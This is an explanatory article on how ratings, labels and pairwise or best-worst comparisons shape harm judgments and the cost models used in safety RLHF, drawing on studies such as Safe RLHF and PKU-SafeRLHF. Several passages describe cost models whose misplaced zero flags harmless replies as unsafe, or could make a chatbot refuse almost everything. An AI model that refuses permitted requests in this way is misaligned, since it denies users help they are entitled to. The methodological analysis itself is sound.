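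The median award for an injury was $1 million when people judged it alone and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial case. The injury awards rose because the comparison led people to take into account that hurting a person is a worse kind of harm than causing a financial loss. Awards for the financial cases didn't change significantly. Ratings of deserved punishment shifted in much the same way. Sunstein and colleagues call any large shift of this kind a "judgment reversal", whether or not the order of the cases flips.

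Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues regard comparative judgment as an improvement, since people would reject the pattern of their own separate judgments if they saw them all together. *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, their reply to critics, acknowledges that Mark Kelman doubted whether coherence matters so much. Sunstein and colleagues also warned that a lawyer could raise or lower an award by choosing which other case the jury sees. Developers face a related problem when they choose what to show next to a reply. When Tripathi and colleagues gave AI judges three replies to rank and then replaced one, the order of the other two reversed in 7 to 17% of cases. Best-worst scaling could have the same problem.

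Hsee and colleagues think that seeing the alternatives usually, but not always, leads to better decisions. For example, a shopper who compares two loudspeakers may buy an ugly one because it sounds slightly better. At home, the shopper can't tell its sound from the other's but is annoyed every day by how it looks. Sunstein's later *Decisions about Decisions* concludes that neither way of judging is reliable and that the right one depends on the goal.

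The choice between comparisons and absolute ratings should depend on how a reply causes harm. The danger of the 500-calorie diet doesn't depend on how the user feels about the reply, so a comparison that makes raters notice the calorie count produces a better label. An insult causes harm through the user's reaction to it, and the user normally sees only one reply. If raters notice that one reply is slightly colder than another only when they see both, the difference may not matter to someone who reads just one.

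Developers can also supply the missing information. If they state on the rating page how many calories an adult normally needs, raters can recognise the danger of reply A without seeing reply B. Hsee and colleagues report that making the difficult feature easier to evaluate can remove the reversal. This would help with filters too, because a filter processes one text at a time even if the people who wrote its policy compared many examples side by side.

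### Tone, length and order

When two replies are about equally harmful, a small difference in style may decide which one a judge picks. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with their four AI judges on general chatbot questions. They recorded which reply each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the rejected reply to sound more assertive, complicated or flattering while keeping its facts and even its errors. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the replies directly, but in only about 9% when they scored each reply separately. The effects were similar for all three styles and all four judges.

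Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a politer answer to an open question can be a better one. In a second test, which had a right answer, the judges had to consider only whether replies followed three formatting instructions, and the researchers made the worse reply more assertive. The prompt told the judges to be objective and ignore length, but the two larger models still became much less accurate in direct comparisons, particularly when the worse reply broke only one or two of the instructions. Their separate scores remained about as accurate as before.

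The order in which replies appear can also affect comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT models partly because those models strongly favoured replies in a particular position. For the other judges, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and combined the results, so order alone doesn't explain the 35%.

These results are a reason for caution about AI raters, but they are weaker evidence about people. Tripathi and colleagues tested no human raters and didn't ask about harm. They cite earlier work in which assertive answers also influenced people, but that work doesn't establish that people's comparisons are more vulnerable than their ratings. The work on evaluability suggests that ratings can be more vulnerable. Hsee and colleagues cite studies in which students gave higher ratings to slick lecturers who taught little than to duller ones who covered the material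 in depth. Herbert Marsh, who reviewed those studies, predicted that students would notice the difference in content if they compared the lecturers directly.

The two findings are compatible if the better method depends on whether a rater can judge the substance of a reply on its own. A rater can check a formatting instruction without seeing another reply, so a comparison adds little except a chance for style to interfere. The depth of a lecture is harder to judge alone, so raters rely on style instead. By this reasoning, tone should distract raters less in separate ratings when a policy covers something they can check, such as whether a reply names a drug dose. Tone may distract them less in a comparison when they must judge how dangerous the dose is without a reference value. These studies did not test this prediction on harm.

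Developers can measure how much style affects comparisons of harm by including some pairs with the same content in two styles. If raters pick the blunter version as more harmful 65% of the time, bluntness adds about 0.62 to a reply's harm score on the Bradley-Terry scale. Developers can subtract this amount from the scores of other blunt replies if the effect is similar across topics. Before doing so, they have to decide whether bluntness is irrelevant to harm. It probably is in instructions for making a weapon, but in a reply to someone considering suicide, the tone may be a large part of the harm.

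## What direct tests of the two formats found

Few researchers have tested the two formats directly on harmful text by having people judge the same items both ways. Hada and colleagues used best-worst scaling to score the offensiveness of 6,000 Reddit comments, but they did not also have people rate the comments on a scale.

The researchers used split-half reliability to check whether repeating the work would produce the same scores. Ordinary agreement figures don't suit this purpose, because best-worst scaling relies on raters disagreeing about comments that are almost equally offensive. The researchers randomly divided the six answers for each set of four comments into two groups of three, calculated every comment's score from each group, and correlated the two sets of scores. The average correlation over 100 random splits was 0.88. Scores based on all six answers should be more reliable,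 and the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how much reliability improves with more data, gives an estimate of 2 × 0.88 / (1 + 0.88) = 0.94.

Kennedy and colleagues also reported a reliability of 0.94 for their hate speech scores, which they built from ratings. The two projects used different comments, raters and statistics, so the matching figures don't show that the formats are equally reliable.

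Tontodimamma, Anzani and Fontanella (2022), in *Comparison of two annotation schemes to derive offensiveness scores in HurtLex*, applied both formats to the words in a lexicon of hateful language. They collected ratings on a five-point scale, which they turned into scores with an item response model, and also used best-worst scaling. For some words, the two methods gave opposite scores. However, the raters judged each word in isolation, and the harm in a chatbot's reply usually depends on much more than its vocabulary.

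### Hate speech in three formats

In *Annotating Hate Speech*, Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers label 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma in three ways. They said whether each tweet was hate speech, rated it from +1 (positive) to −3 (open incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination), or picked the most and least hateful of four tweets.

By majority vote, 16% of the tweets were hate speech. A yes/no label puts the other 84% in one category, but their ratings differed. Only about 27% of all tweets had a neutral or positive average rating, while half were negative about the group but polite.

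The three tasks differed in more than their format. The yes/no instructions defined hate speech and listed exceptions, such as slurs. The rating scale deliberately avoided the term and described the tweet's tone and the writer's attitude. Some differences in the results may therefore come from what raters were asked rather than from the answer format.

To find out which labels make better training data, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each set and tested how well it predicted the labels of other tweets. They first converted the ratings and best-worst scores into yes/no labels, trying several cut-offs. The table shows some of the results, along with the F1 score for flagging every tweet as hateful.

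| Labels | Share of hateful tweets | Classifier's F1 on hateful tweets | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 16% | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Ratings, cut-off −0.5 | 25% | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Ratings, cut-off −1 | 10% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Best-worst, cut-off 0 | 45% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Best-worst, cut-off 0.25 | 26% | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Best-worst, cut-off 0.5 | 13% | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Poletto and colleagues concluded that best-worst scaling had the most potential for training hate speech detectors, partly because of the F1 score of 0.60 in the fourth row. But a high F1 is easier to reach when more tweets count as hateful. At that cut-off, 45% of tweets count as hateful, and flagging every tweet would have produced a slightly higher F1 than the classifier did.

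The fairer comparison is between rows with a similar share of hateful tweets. When about a quarter of the tweets are hateful, best-worst scaling scores 0.44 and ratings score 0.36. At lower shares, the two are nearly level. The yes/no labels do about as well as best-worst labels would be expected to at the same share, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer best-worst scaling to a simple yes or no. It also tested each classifier against labels from its own format, which shows how predictable the labels are but not whether they are right.

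Best-worst scaling was the most expensive and took the longest. The rating task cost about as much as the yes/no task but took twice as long.

### Sentiment and gestures

Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran a more careful comparison on a milder subject. Crowdworkers judged how positive 3,207 English words and short phrases were, both on a nine-point scale and by best-worst scaling. Each format received 20 answers per term. When the researchers split the answers in half, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was wider with fewer answers. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with three answers per term, while ratings needed ten.

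This makes best-worst scaling look more than three times as efficient, but each answer requires reading four terms. With three answers per term, raters read each term 12 times on average, compared with ten times for the ratings. Reading time hardly matters for single words, but if raters had to read four long chatbot replies for every answer, most or all of the advantage could disappear.

The format made the most difference for phrases that are hard to judge. For phrases with a negation, such as "not hurt", the split-half reliability was 0.91 with best-worst scaling and 0.78 with ratings. For the 83 of these phrases that were positive overall, it was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. These positive phrases probably don't differ much in how positive they are, which lowers the correlation in either format, but it fell much further with ratings. Chatbot replies that describe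 something dangerous while warning against it might cause similar problems, although they are very different from two-word phrases.

The ratings were also unstable over time. The researchers showed 180 terms to the same people twice, a few minutes to a few days apart, and 37% of the ratings changed. Changes were more common after longer intervals, and the average change was 1.27 points. The researchers didn't run a matching test for best-worst scaling, so it isn't clear how often people would have changed those answers.

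In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert and Kucherenko (2021) had 100 people use both formats to judge videos of an animated figure that gestured as it spoke. Each person saw ten pairs of videos. In one half of the session, they picked the more human-like video in each pair or called the two equal, and in the other half they rated each video from 1 to 5.

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in average scores that comes from the videos rather than the raters. For the average of 12 people, it was 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take about 25 people giving ratings to match the reliability of 12 making comparisons. For single raters, weighted kappa was only 0.23 for comparisons and 0.14 for ratings, so one person's answer was unreliable in either format.

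Part of the gap may come from differences in how people use the rating scale. The researchers chose a version of the intraclass correlation that counts a constant difference between raters as disagreement. If one person rates every video a point higher than another does, measured agreement falls, although this doesn't affect which video each person prefers.

The two formats ranked the videos similarly but not identically, with a rank correlation of about 0.45. Both showed a larger difference in quality between one pair of gesture-generating models than between another. Wolfert and Kucherenko found no strong reason to prefer either format overall. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that raters of visual aesthetics also agreed more in comparisons than in ratings.

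### Which format is faster

Participants in the gesture study took 25 seconds to compare two videos and 31 seconds to rate both. The comparison page let them play both videos at once, which may explain some of the difference. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people took an average of 10.2 seconds to rate how well a caption described an image and 9.5 seconds to choose between two captioned images. Three of the eight were slower at choosing. In an earlier study of paintings, which that paper cites, a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10.

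The time a comparison saves probably depends on how long the items take to view or read. People take in a painting almost at once, so most of the 27 seconds must go into choosing a number. A 300-word chatbot reply takes more than a minute to read, and a comparison requires reading two. The rater may decide more quickly, but a developer who pays by the hour could still get fewer judgments for the same money, especially if each reply appears in several comparisons with different raters.

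### A simulation with known answers

These experiments can measure consistency but not accuracy, because nobody knows the true sentiment of a phrase or the true severity of a reply. In a simulation, researchers can set the true values. In *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 raters and 512 items, which could stand for online comments of varying toxicity. The true values followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an item counted as toxic if its value was above 0.

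In one method, three raters gave each item a yes/no label and the majority decided. In the other, raters compared random pairs of items, and the researchers turned the results into scores with the Elo system from chess. When an item wins a comparison, its score rises and the other item's score falls by the same amount. All items start at 0, so the average score stays at 0. The researchers labeled every item with a positive score as toxic.

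Comparisons did better when raters' toxicity thresholds varied widely, but this follows directly from how the simulation works. The simulated comparisons don't use thresholds, so varying the thresholds can hurt only the yes/no labels. For example, if an item has a true value of 0.3 and raters' perceptions of it have a standard deviation of 0.5, the majority wrongly passes it 18% of the time when every threshold is 0, and 26% of the time when the thresholds vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

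When the researchers varied only how much raters' perceptions of the same item differed, comparisons and votes were equally accurate for the same number of answers. Comparisons were more accurate only when the researchers collected more of them than votes. The same was true when some raters answered at random.

Comparisons had another advantage because the true cut-off was the average item. The Elo scores are centred on that average, so nobody had to set the cut-off. Real harm thresholds rarely fall at the average. If 3.66% of replies are harmful, as in the data of Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, and the scores spread evenly around their average, this method would label half of all replies harmful. Even with every reply in the correct order, 93% of the flagged replies would be harmless.

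The choice of cut-off also explains much of the finding that comparisons reduced the effect of prejudice. Narimanzadeh and colleagues gave half of the items a feature that should have been irrelevant, such as something in the author's profile picture, and made raters perceive those items as about 0.78 lower on average. This lowers the average of all items by 0.39, and the comparison method's cut-off falls with it. The affected items therefore end up only 0.39 too low relative to that cut-off, compared with the full 0.78 for yes/no raters, whose thresholds don't move. The comparison method also places the other items 0.39 too high, but the researchers measured bias only on the items with the feature, so their measure leaves out this error.

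The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items, a finding that depends less on these assumptions. Going from 500 items to 5,000 would take about 14 times as many comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 100 times as many. The same pattern appeared when people judged which of two Twitter conversations about climate change contained more disagreement. That experiment covered 41 conversations and had no yes/no labels, so it doesn't test which format is more accurate.

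### Why agreement can't be compared across formats

In the hate speech study, the raters were unanimous on about 70% of tweets when they gave yes/no labels, 40% with best-worst scaling and 25% with ratings. Poletto and colleagues warn that these figures are not comparable, and a rough estimate of chance agreement shows how misleading it would be to conclude from them that yes/no labels are the most reliable. Three people who flag tweets at random will often agree, because they will usually all say no.

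| Format | Unanimous | Expected by chance | Share of the remaining room filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 70% | 52–60% | 25–38% |
| Best-worst scaling | 40% | 6% | 36% |
| Ratings | 25% | 15% | 12% |

The estimate for yes/no labels assumes that each rater flags 16 to 20% of the tweets. The estimate for best-worst scaling assumes that raters pick one of four tweets at random. The estimate for ratings assumes that raters use the scale about as often as the average ratings suggest. After the correction, yes/no labels and best-worst scaling are about equal.

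The ratings still come last. But unanimity is a strict test for a scale, since raters with different thresholds can agree about which tweet is worse without giving the same rating. Researchers therefore often convert ratings into comparisons by assuming that a rater who gave one item a 4 and another a 2 would have picked the first.

Minni and colleagues converted their eight raters' scores for ten captions into pairwise comparisons. On average, two raters agreed on 85% of these comparisons. When the raters compared captioned images directly, they agreed 95% of the time for two different images and 90% for two captions of the same image.

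However, the conversion leaves out every pair of captions to which a rater gave the same score. In the study's individual ratings, the average rater gave equal scores to 12 of the 45 pairs that ten captions form, and one person, who used only 1s and 5s, did so for 24. The 85% therefore covers only pairs in which both raters saw a difference, while in the direct comparisons they had to choose even if they saw none. This makes the ratings look better than they should. Counting all the ties as disagreements would have the opposite effect, because two raters who both find two captions equally good do agree.

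The direct comparisons also varied in difficulty. According to the average scores in the original dataset, the captions for different images were 2.57 points apart on a five-point scale, so the choice was usually obvious. The captions for the same image were only 1.16 points apart, closer to the average gap of 1.39 between the ten captions that people rated. It is therefore fairer to compare 90% with 85%. With eight raters and ten questions, one answer that differs from all the others lowers the average agreement by 2.5 percentage points, so two such answers would account for this gap.

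A better test is to calculate final scores separately from two independent groups of raters in each format, with the same total rater time for each format, and see which format's scores agree more closely between the groups. The sentiment study comes nearest to this, although it equalised the number of answers rather than the time. Even this test can't detect errors that all raters share, such as picking the ruder reply as more harmful regardless of its content.

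### When the formats contradict each other

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot replies agree. They used 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group of 13 crowdworkers rated each reply from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose the better reply in each pair or called the two equal. Both groups had to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The researchers combined three people's answers for each item and converted the ratings into comparisons. They also had GPT-3.5 do both tasks for about 42,000 pairs.

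The paper reports that the two formats disagreed in 58% of cases for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but its tables give 59.4% for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. The tables also show that most of the disagreements were not reversals.

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite verdicts | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Human raters using the two formats preferred opposite replies in only about a quarter of their disagreements. In the rest, one group saw a difference and the other didn't. Some of this is to be expected, because about 80% of the replies were rated above 4, which left few points to separate them.

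Among pairs with a clear winner in both formats, the verdicts were still opposite in 34% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Overall, the human verdicts from the two formats matched only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.11.

The format may not be the main cause of the disagreement, though. Bansal and colleagues also checked a fourth person's comparisons against the majority of the other three, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. The same scoring gives 40.6 + 45.0 / 2 = 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons. Ratings thus matched comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons matched other people's. Much of the disagreement is probably ordinary inconsistency between raters. The format may still have had some effect, because verdicts that combine three people's answers should be steadier than one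 person's.

Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. People who saw both replies at once rated them on the same scale, and their ratings disagreed with the separate ratings in 58% of cases. Either seeing the replies together changed people's judgments, or the judgments would have varied this much anyway. The researchers would have needed to collect the separate ratings twice to tell which.

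The disagreements were more common when the replies were similar in quality. When both formats produced the same winner, its average rating was 1.58 points higher than the loser's. When they produced opposite winners, the gap was 1.28 points. In a smaller set of examples, raters also explained their answers. The paper's abstract describes people who gave denser replies higher ratings but preferred accuracy in comparisons. In the example the paper discusses most, people instead preferred the denser reply in the comparison but gave it a lower rating. The explanations therefore show that people may look for different things in each format, but they don't show that either format consistently favours a particular quality.

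Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the choice of format affects the finished model. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca replies to each of 553 new prompts. People judged these replies against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, in both formats. When people made comparisons, Alpaca's replies won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people gave ratings instead, the reward model trained on ratings did better, improving the win rate by 5.0 points, compared with 4.3 for the one trained on comparisons.

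Each reward model thus won in the format it had been trained on, but the lead in the second case is only 0.7 points, or about four of the 553 prompts. The pattern was clearer with GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different type of reward model. The version trained on ratings won 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated the replies and lost 43.9% to 47.3% when it compared them. The reversal remained when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs before training, so the training method doesn't explain it. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so any bias it had in one format could have affected both the training and the test. The risk for developers is that a model trained on comparisons will look better in comparisons than it does to users, who normally see one reply at a time.

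Alpaca and GPT-3.5 are now far behind current models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Even in the original study, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed in 50% of cases, less often than GPT-3.5's. But the mismatch in ties persisted in the 2025 tests by Tripathi and colleagues. When both replies followed every instruction, newer judges must have scored them equally but named a winner in the comparison for at least 78% of the pairs. Style also swayed these judges more in comparisons, so some contradictions between the formats may be errors in the comparisons rather than differences that the ratings missed.

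### How much of the evidence concerns harm

Only the tests on Italian tweets and on the words in HurtLex are about harmful language, and neither uses chatbot replies. Bansal and colleagues did use chatbot replies, but harmlessness was one of three criteria, and most of the prompts were everyday questions and tasks. They list the format's effect on judgments of harmfulness as future work. The other experiments are about sentiment, gestures, captions and aesthetics.

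The advantage of comparisons might be larger for harm than for these subjects. People have probably never had to decide how human-like a gesture must be to be acceptable, but many have firm and conflicting views about what a chatbot should refuse to say. Differences in thresholds would then be a bigger problem for ratings of harm. But harmful replies can differ in kind, which makes them harder to compare than two captions for the same photograph.

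An experiment on harm would need the same people to judge the same replies in both formats, then repeat some judgments in each format about a week later. The repeats would show how often people contradict themselves when the format stays the same. Researchers need to know this to work out how much of the disagreement between formats is due to the format itself. Wolfert and Kucherenko had the same people use both formats but didn't repeat the judgments. Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeated some of the ratings but none of the comparisons.

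## How each format becomes a training signal

A reward or cost model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single score for a reply instead of predicting the next word. Developers train it by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the scores fit the raters' judgments badly. Ratings, yes/no labels and comparisons each have their own loss, and the loss determines what a score such as 2 means.

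### Three losses

Let s be the score of a reply, with higher scores for more harm. The losses for a single judgment are:

- regression on a rating r: (s − r)²
- classification on a label y: −log σ(y × s)
- Bradley-Terry on a pair: −log σ(s_A − s_B)

The label y is +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. In the pair, A is the reply the rater found more harmful. The logistic curve σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

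Suppose the model gives the 500-calorie diet a score of 1. If a rater gave the diet a 2, the regression loss is 1. A classifier with the same score predicts a 73% chance that the rater will call the diet harmful, so its loss is 0.31 if they do and 1.31 if they don't. The pair loss also requires the model's score for a second reply. If the diet with laxatives gets a 3, the model predicts an 88% chance that the rater will find it worse.

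When several raters disagree, the regression loss is lowest at their average rating. If seven out of ten label a reply harmful, the classification loss is lowest at a score of 0.85, because σ(0.85) is 0.7. If seven out of ten find reply A worse than reply B, the pair loss is lowest when A scores 0.85 more than B. The first 0.85 is how far one reply's score lies above the harm threshold, while the second is the gap between two replies' scores.

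A regression model learns both severity and how raters use the scale on average, including any shift caused by the other items in the batch. It also treats the ratings as an interval scale, since the loss is the same for predicting 1 when a reply is rated 2 as for predicting 3 when a reply is rated 4.

### The missing zero

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, and training on the pair loss doesn't set one. Suppose a model scores two replies to the same prompt −3 and −1, and a rater found the second one more harmful. Adding 5 to both scores makes them 2 and 4, but the model still predicts the rater's choice with probability 0.88, and the pair loss is still 0.13. If zero marks the harm threshold, though, the shift has changed both replies from harmless to harmful.

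The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because raters normally compare replies to the same prompt. A model could add 5 to the score of every reply about diets and subtract 5 from the score of every reply about weapons without changing the loss, and a crash diet might then score higher than a bomb recipe. In a real model these constants can't vary freely, since the same weights are used for every prompt, but the loss doesn't correct differences that arise between them.

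As a result, a finished model's scores can look strange. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe reward models they trained at the chip company NVIDIA. The best one gave replies scores from −33.5 to 2.7, with higher scores for better replies. A reply that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair.

This matters to a developer who wants to keep harm below a limit, but not to one who only needs a ranking of the replies to each prompt.

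### Safe RLHF and the imagined reply

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, supplied the zero by collecting labels as well as comparisons. Their crowdworkers labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. The workers then ranked pairs of replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings with the ordinary pair loss. They trained a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the labels together, with this loss for each pair:

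loss = −log σ(C_A − C_B) − log σ(y_A × C_A) − log σ(y_B × C_B)

C is the cost, or the model's harm score, and A is again the more harmful reply. The first term is the pair loss, and the other two are classification losses, one for each reply.

Dai and colleagues point out that the label terms also follow the Bradley-Terry model, because each label works like a comparison with an imagined reply that lies exactly on the harm threshold and has a cost of 0. If reply A is labeled harmful, the label term uses the probability that A is worse than the imagined reply, which is σ(C_A − 0), or σ(C_A). If A is labeled harmless, the term uses the probability that the imagined reply is worse, which is σ(−C_A).

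The table shows how the labels settle the earlier example.

| Costs of the two replies | Pair term | Label terms if both are harmful | Label terms if both are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and −1 | 0.13 | 4.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 6.15 |

If the raters labelled both replies harmful, the model can reduce its loss from 4.49 to 0.27 by moving their costs above zero. But the imagined reply is the same for everyone only if raters share a threshold for harm. If one rater counts rudeness as harmful and another counts only physical danger, the model will learn a zero somewhere between their thresholds.

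In the later rounds of training, Dai and colleagues also added a small penalty on the square of each cost. This penalty stops the model from adding an arbitrary constant to every cost, but it can't replace the labels. With comparisons alone, it would put zero midway between the costs of the two replies in a pair, even if both were bomb recipes.

The crowdworkers agreed with each other 66.5% of the time on safety and 69.0% on helpfulness. When they gave a single overall preference instead, they agreed 61.7% of the time. If these figures all refer to choices between two replies, they correspond to kappas of about 0.33, 0.38 and 0.23. This supports asking about harm and helpfulness separately, but it doesn't show whether ratings or comparisons are more reliable.

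In tests on data from all three rounds of training, a cost model ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly and matched 85.8% of the safety labels. The lower accuracy on pairs doesn't mean that the model learned less from the comparisons, because many pairs contain two harmful or two harmless replies, which are harder to tell apart, and the raters often disagreed.

Dai and colleagues also used the scores of a plain safety classifier as the cost. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting chatbot was much less harmless than the one trained with the full method. They explain that the comparisons show the direction of improvement, while the labels show when the chatbot is safe enough. A label gives every harmful reply the same target, so training on labels does little to make a classifier score a vague bomb recipe below a detailed one. The chatbot may therefore get little credit for moving from the detailed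 recipe to the vague one.

### A limit on the average cost

Dai and colleagues wanted to make the chatbot as helpful as possible while keeping the cost of every reply at or below 0. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every reply, they limited the average instead:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit

The training objective was the reward minus the cost, with the cost multiplied by a weight λ. λ rose while the average cost was above a set limit and fell while it was below. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

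Unlike a method with a fixed weight, this one needs a zero point on the cost scale. If λ is always 2, adding 5 to every cost lowers every combined score by 10 and changes nothing else. If λ depends on whether the average cost exceeds the limit, adding 5 could make the chatbot refuse almost everything. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable weight. Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the original model's replies to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% after three rounds of training. The original model was Alpaca-7B, which was small and easy to improve, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models.

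A limit on the average cost can also let harmful replies through. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of two replies with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, although the second reply is clearly harmful. Lowering the limit to −3 doesn't solve the problem, because costs of −11 and 5 average −3 and would still meet it.

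Averaging the costs can understate harm because they are log-odds. A reply with a cost of −10 has almost no chance of being harmful, and a reply with a cost of 5 has a 99% chance, so about half the replies in an equal mix of the two would be harmful. But their average cost is −2.5, which corresponds to only an 8% chance of harm. Lowering the cost of an already harmless reply can therefore offset a harmful reply in the average without helping any user.

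Peng and colleagues replace every negative cost with 0 before averaging. The average in their example is then 2.5, which exceeds the limit. They also tested a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training with the ordinary limit didn't make the model safer, but training with their version reduced the number of unsafe replies. Their method depends even more on zero being set correctly, because it ignores how far below zero a reply's cost is.

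### Do the comparisons outweigh the labels?

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object to training a cost model on comparisons at all. They argue that the comparisons outnumber the labels, so a harmless reply can get a positive cost just because raters compared it with even more harmless ones.

In their example, reply 1 is very safe and has a fixed cost of −0.9. Reply 2 is also labelled harmless, but raters always find it slightly worse than reply 1, so the comparisons push its cost up while the label pushes it down. For K replies, Pandit and colleagues count K labels and K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. With five replies, there are two comparisons for every label, and the loss is lowest when reply 2 has a cost of about 0.1, which is on the harmful side of zero.

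But the loss that Dai and colleagues published has two label terms for every pair, one for each reply. If a reply appears in four pairs, its label counts four times. Every comparison that pushes reply 2 up therefore comes with a label term that pushes it down, and the two forces balance when

σ(C₂) = σ(C₁ − C₂), so C₂ = C₁ / 2 = −0.45

Because the number of pairs cancels out, reply 2 ends up on the harmless side, halfway between reply 1 and zero. The objection would apply to a developer who counted each label only once.

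Pandit and colleagues also calculate a loss of 12.2 for a pair whose costs are already in the right order, −0.92 for the harmless reply and 2.61 for the harmful one. But they put the harmless reply where the formula expects the more harmful one. With the replies in the correct places, the loss is about 0.44.

They are right, however, that comparisons push the costs of two harmless replies apart. A cost of −0.45 implies a 39% chance of harm, which is far too high for a reply that every rater labelled harmless. The cost is still negative, which correctly marks the reply as harmless, but costs like this raise the average and could make a chatbot more cautious than its developer intended.

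Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on 2,500 examples, using labels alone. They then ran both cost models on 1,000 replies from the original Safe RLHF chatbot. Their model classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714. The original cost model classified only 94 as safe, and experts agreed on 86, so it wrongly flagged at least 628 safe replies. One reply it classified as unsafe only advised calling a locksmith or waiting.

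These results show that the original model's zero was badly misplaced on this data, but they don't show that comparisons caused the error. The researchers deliberately included harmless replies with alarming words such as "hacking" in the new model's training examples, and these were the kind of reply that the original model got wrong. To isolate the effect of the format, they would have needed to train both kinds of model on the same replies.

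### Severity levels

A yes/no label doesn't distinguish an insult from a bomb recipe. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to Safe RLHF from the same university, added three severity levels for harmful replies. Minor harm needs no outside help. Moderate harm requires a government or professional agency to step in, and severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. For privacy, its examples range from revealing a friend's contact details to leaking millions of health records.

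These definitions describe consequences, so they leave raters less room to use the scale in their own way than a number from 0 to 4 does. Kennedy and colleagues expected concrete answer options like these to bring raters' thresholds closer together. The dataset can't be used to test this, because the annotators saw labels suggested by GPT-4, which would make them agree more under any definitions.

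Ji and colleagues trained a filter on the severity levels. The filter distinguished safe from unsafe replies with 93% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 85% when it also had to identify the level. The F1 score was 0.81 for moderate harm, 0.67 for severe harm and 0.49 for minor harm. Minor harm is next to the harm threshold, where mistakes are likely, and judging from the published error rates, it made up only about 3% of the test data.

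The levels are too coarse to replace comparisons. The guidelines required annotators to rank two replies even if both had the same level, unless they were nearly identical. A developer could turn the levels into the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and train a regression model on them, but the loss would weight the step from minor to moderate the same as the step from moderate to severe, which is hard to defend when the definitions run from personal discomfort to mass casualties.

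### Ratings and preferences for the same replies

Pandit and colleagues' comparison of cost models mixed the effects of format and data. Wang and colleagues avoided this in a study of helpfulness, in which three to five annotators judged most pairs of replies. The annotators first rated each reply on a five-point scale, then said which one was slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie.

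Ratings and preferences mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in ratings. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons showed differences that were not in the ratings. But the preferences were noisy at first, with a weighted kappa of 0.49, which rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying answers, disputed pairs and pairs with no clear winner. The helpfulness ratings had reached 0.79 after separate cleaning.

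The researchers tried three versions of the pair loss. The plain version doesn't take into account how strong a preference is. In the margin version, −log σ(s_A − s_B − m), the preferred reply A has to score higher than reply B by a margin m, which is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". The scaled version, −m log σ(s_A − s_B), multiplies the plain loss by m, which gives strong preferences more weight. If A is much better and the model scores it 1 point higher than B, the plain loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13.

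The table shows how often the resulting models picked the better reply in RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs. The safety pairs test whether a model picks the right reply to an unsafe request.

| Training | Overall | Safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, regression | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Preferences, plain | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Preferences, margin | 91.5% | 94.6% |
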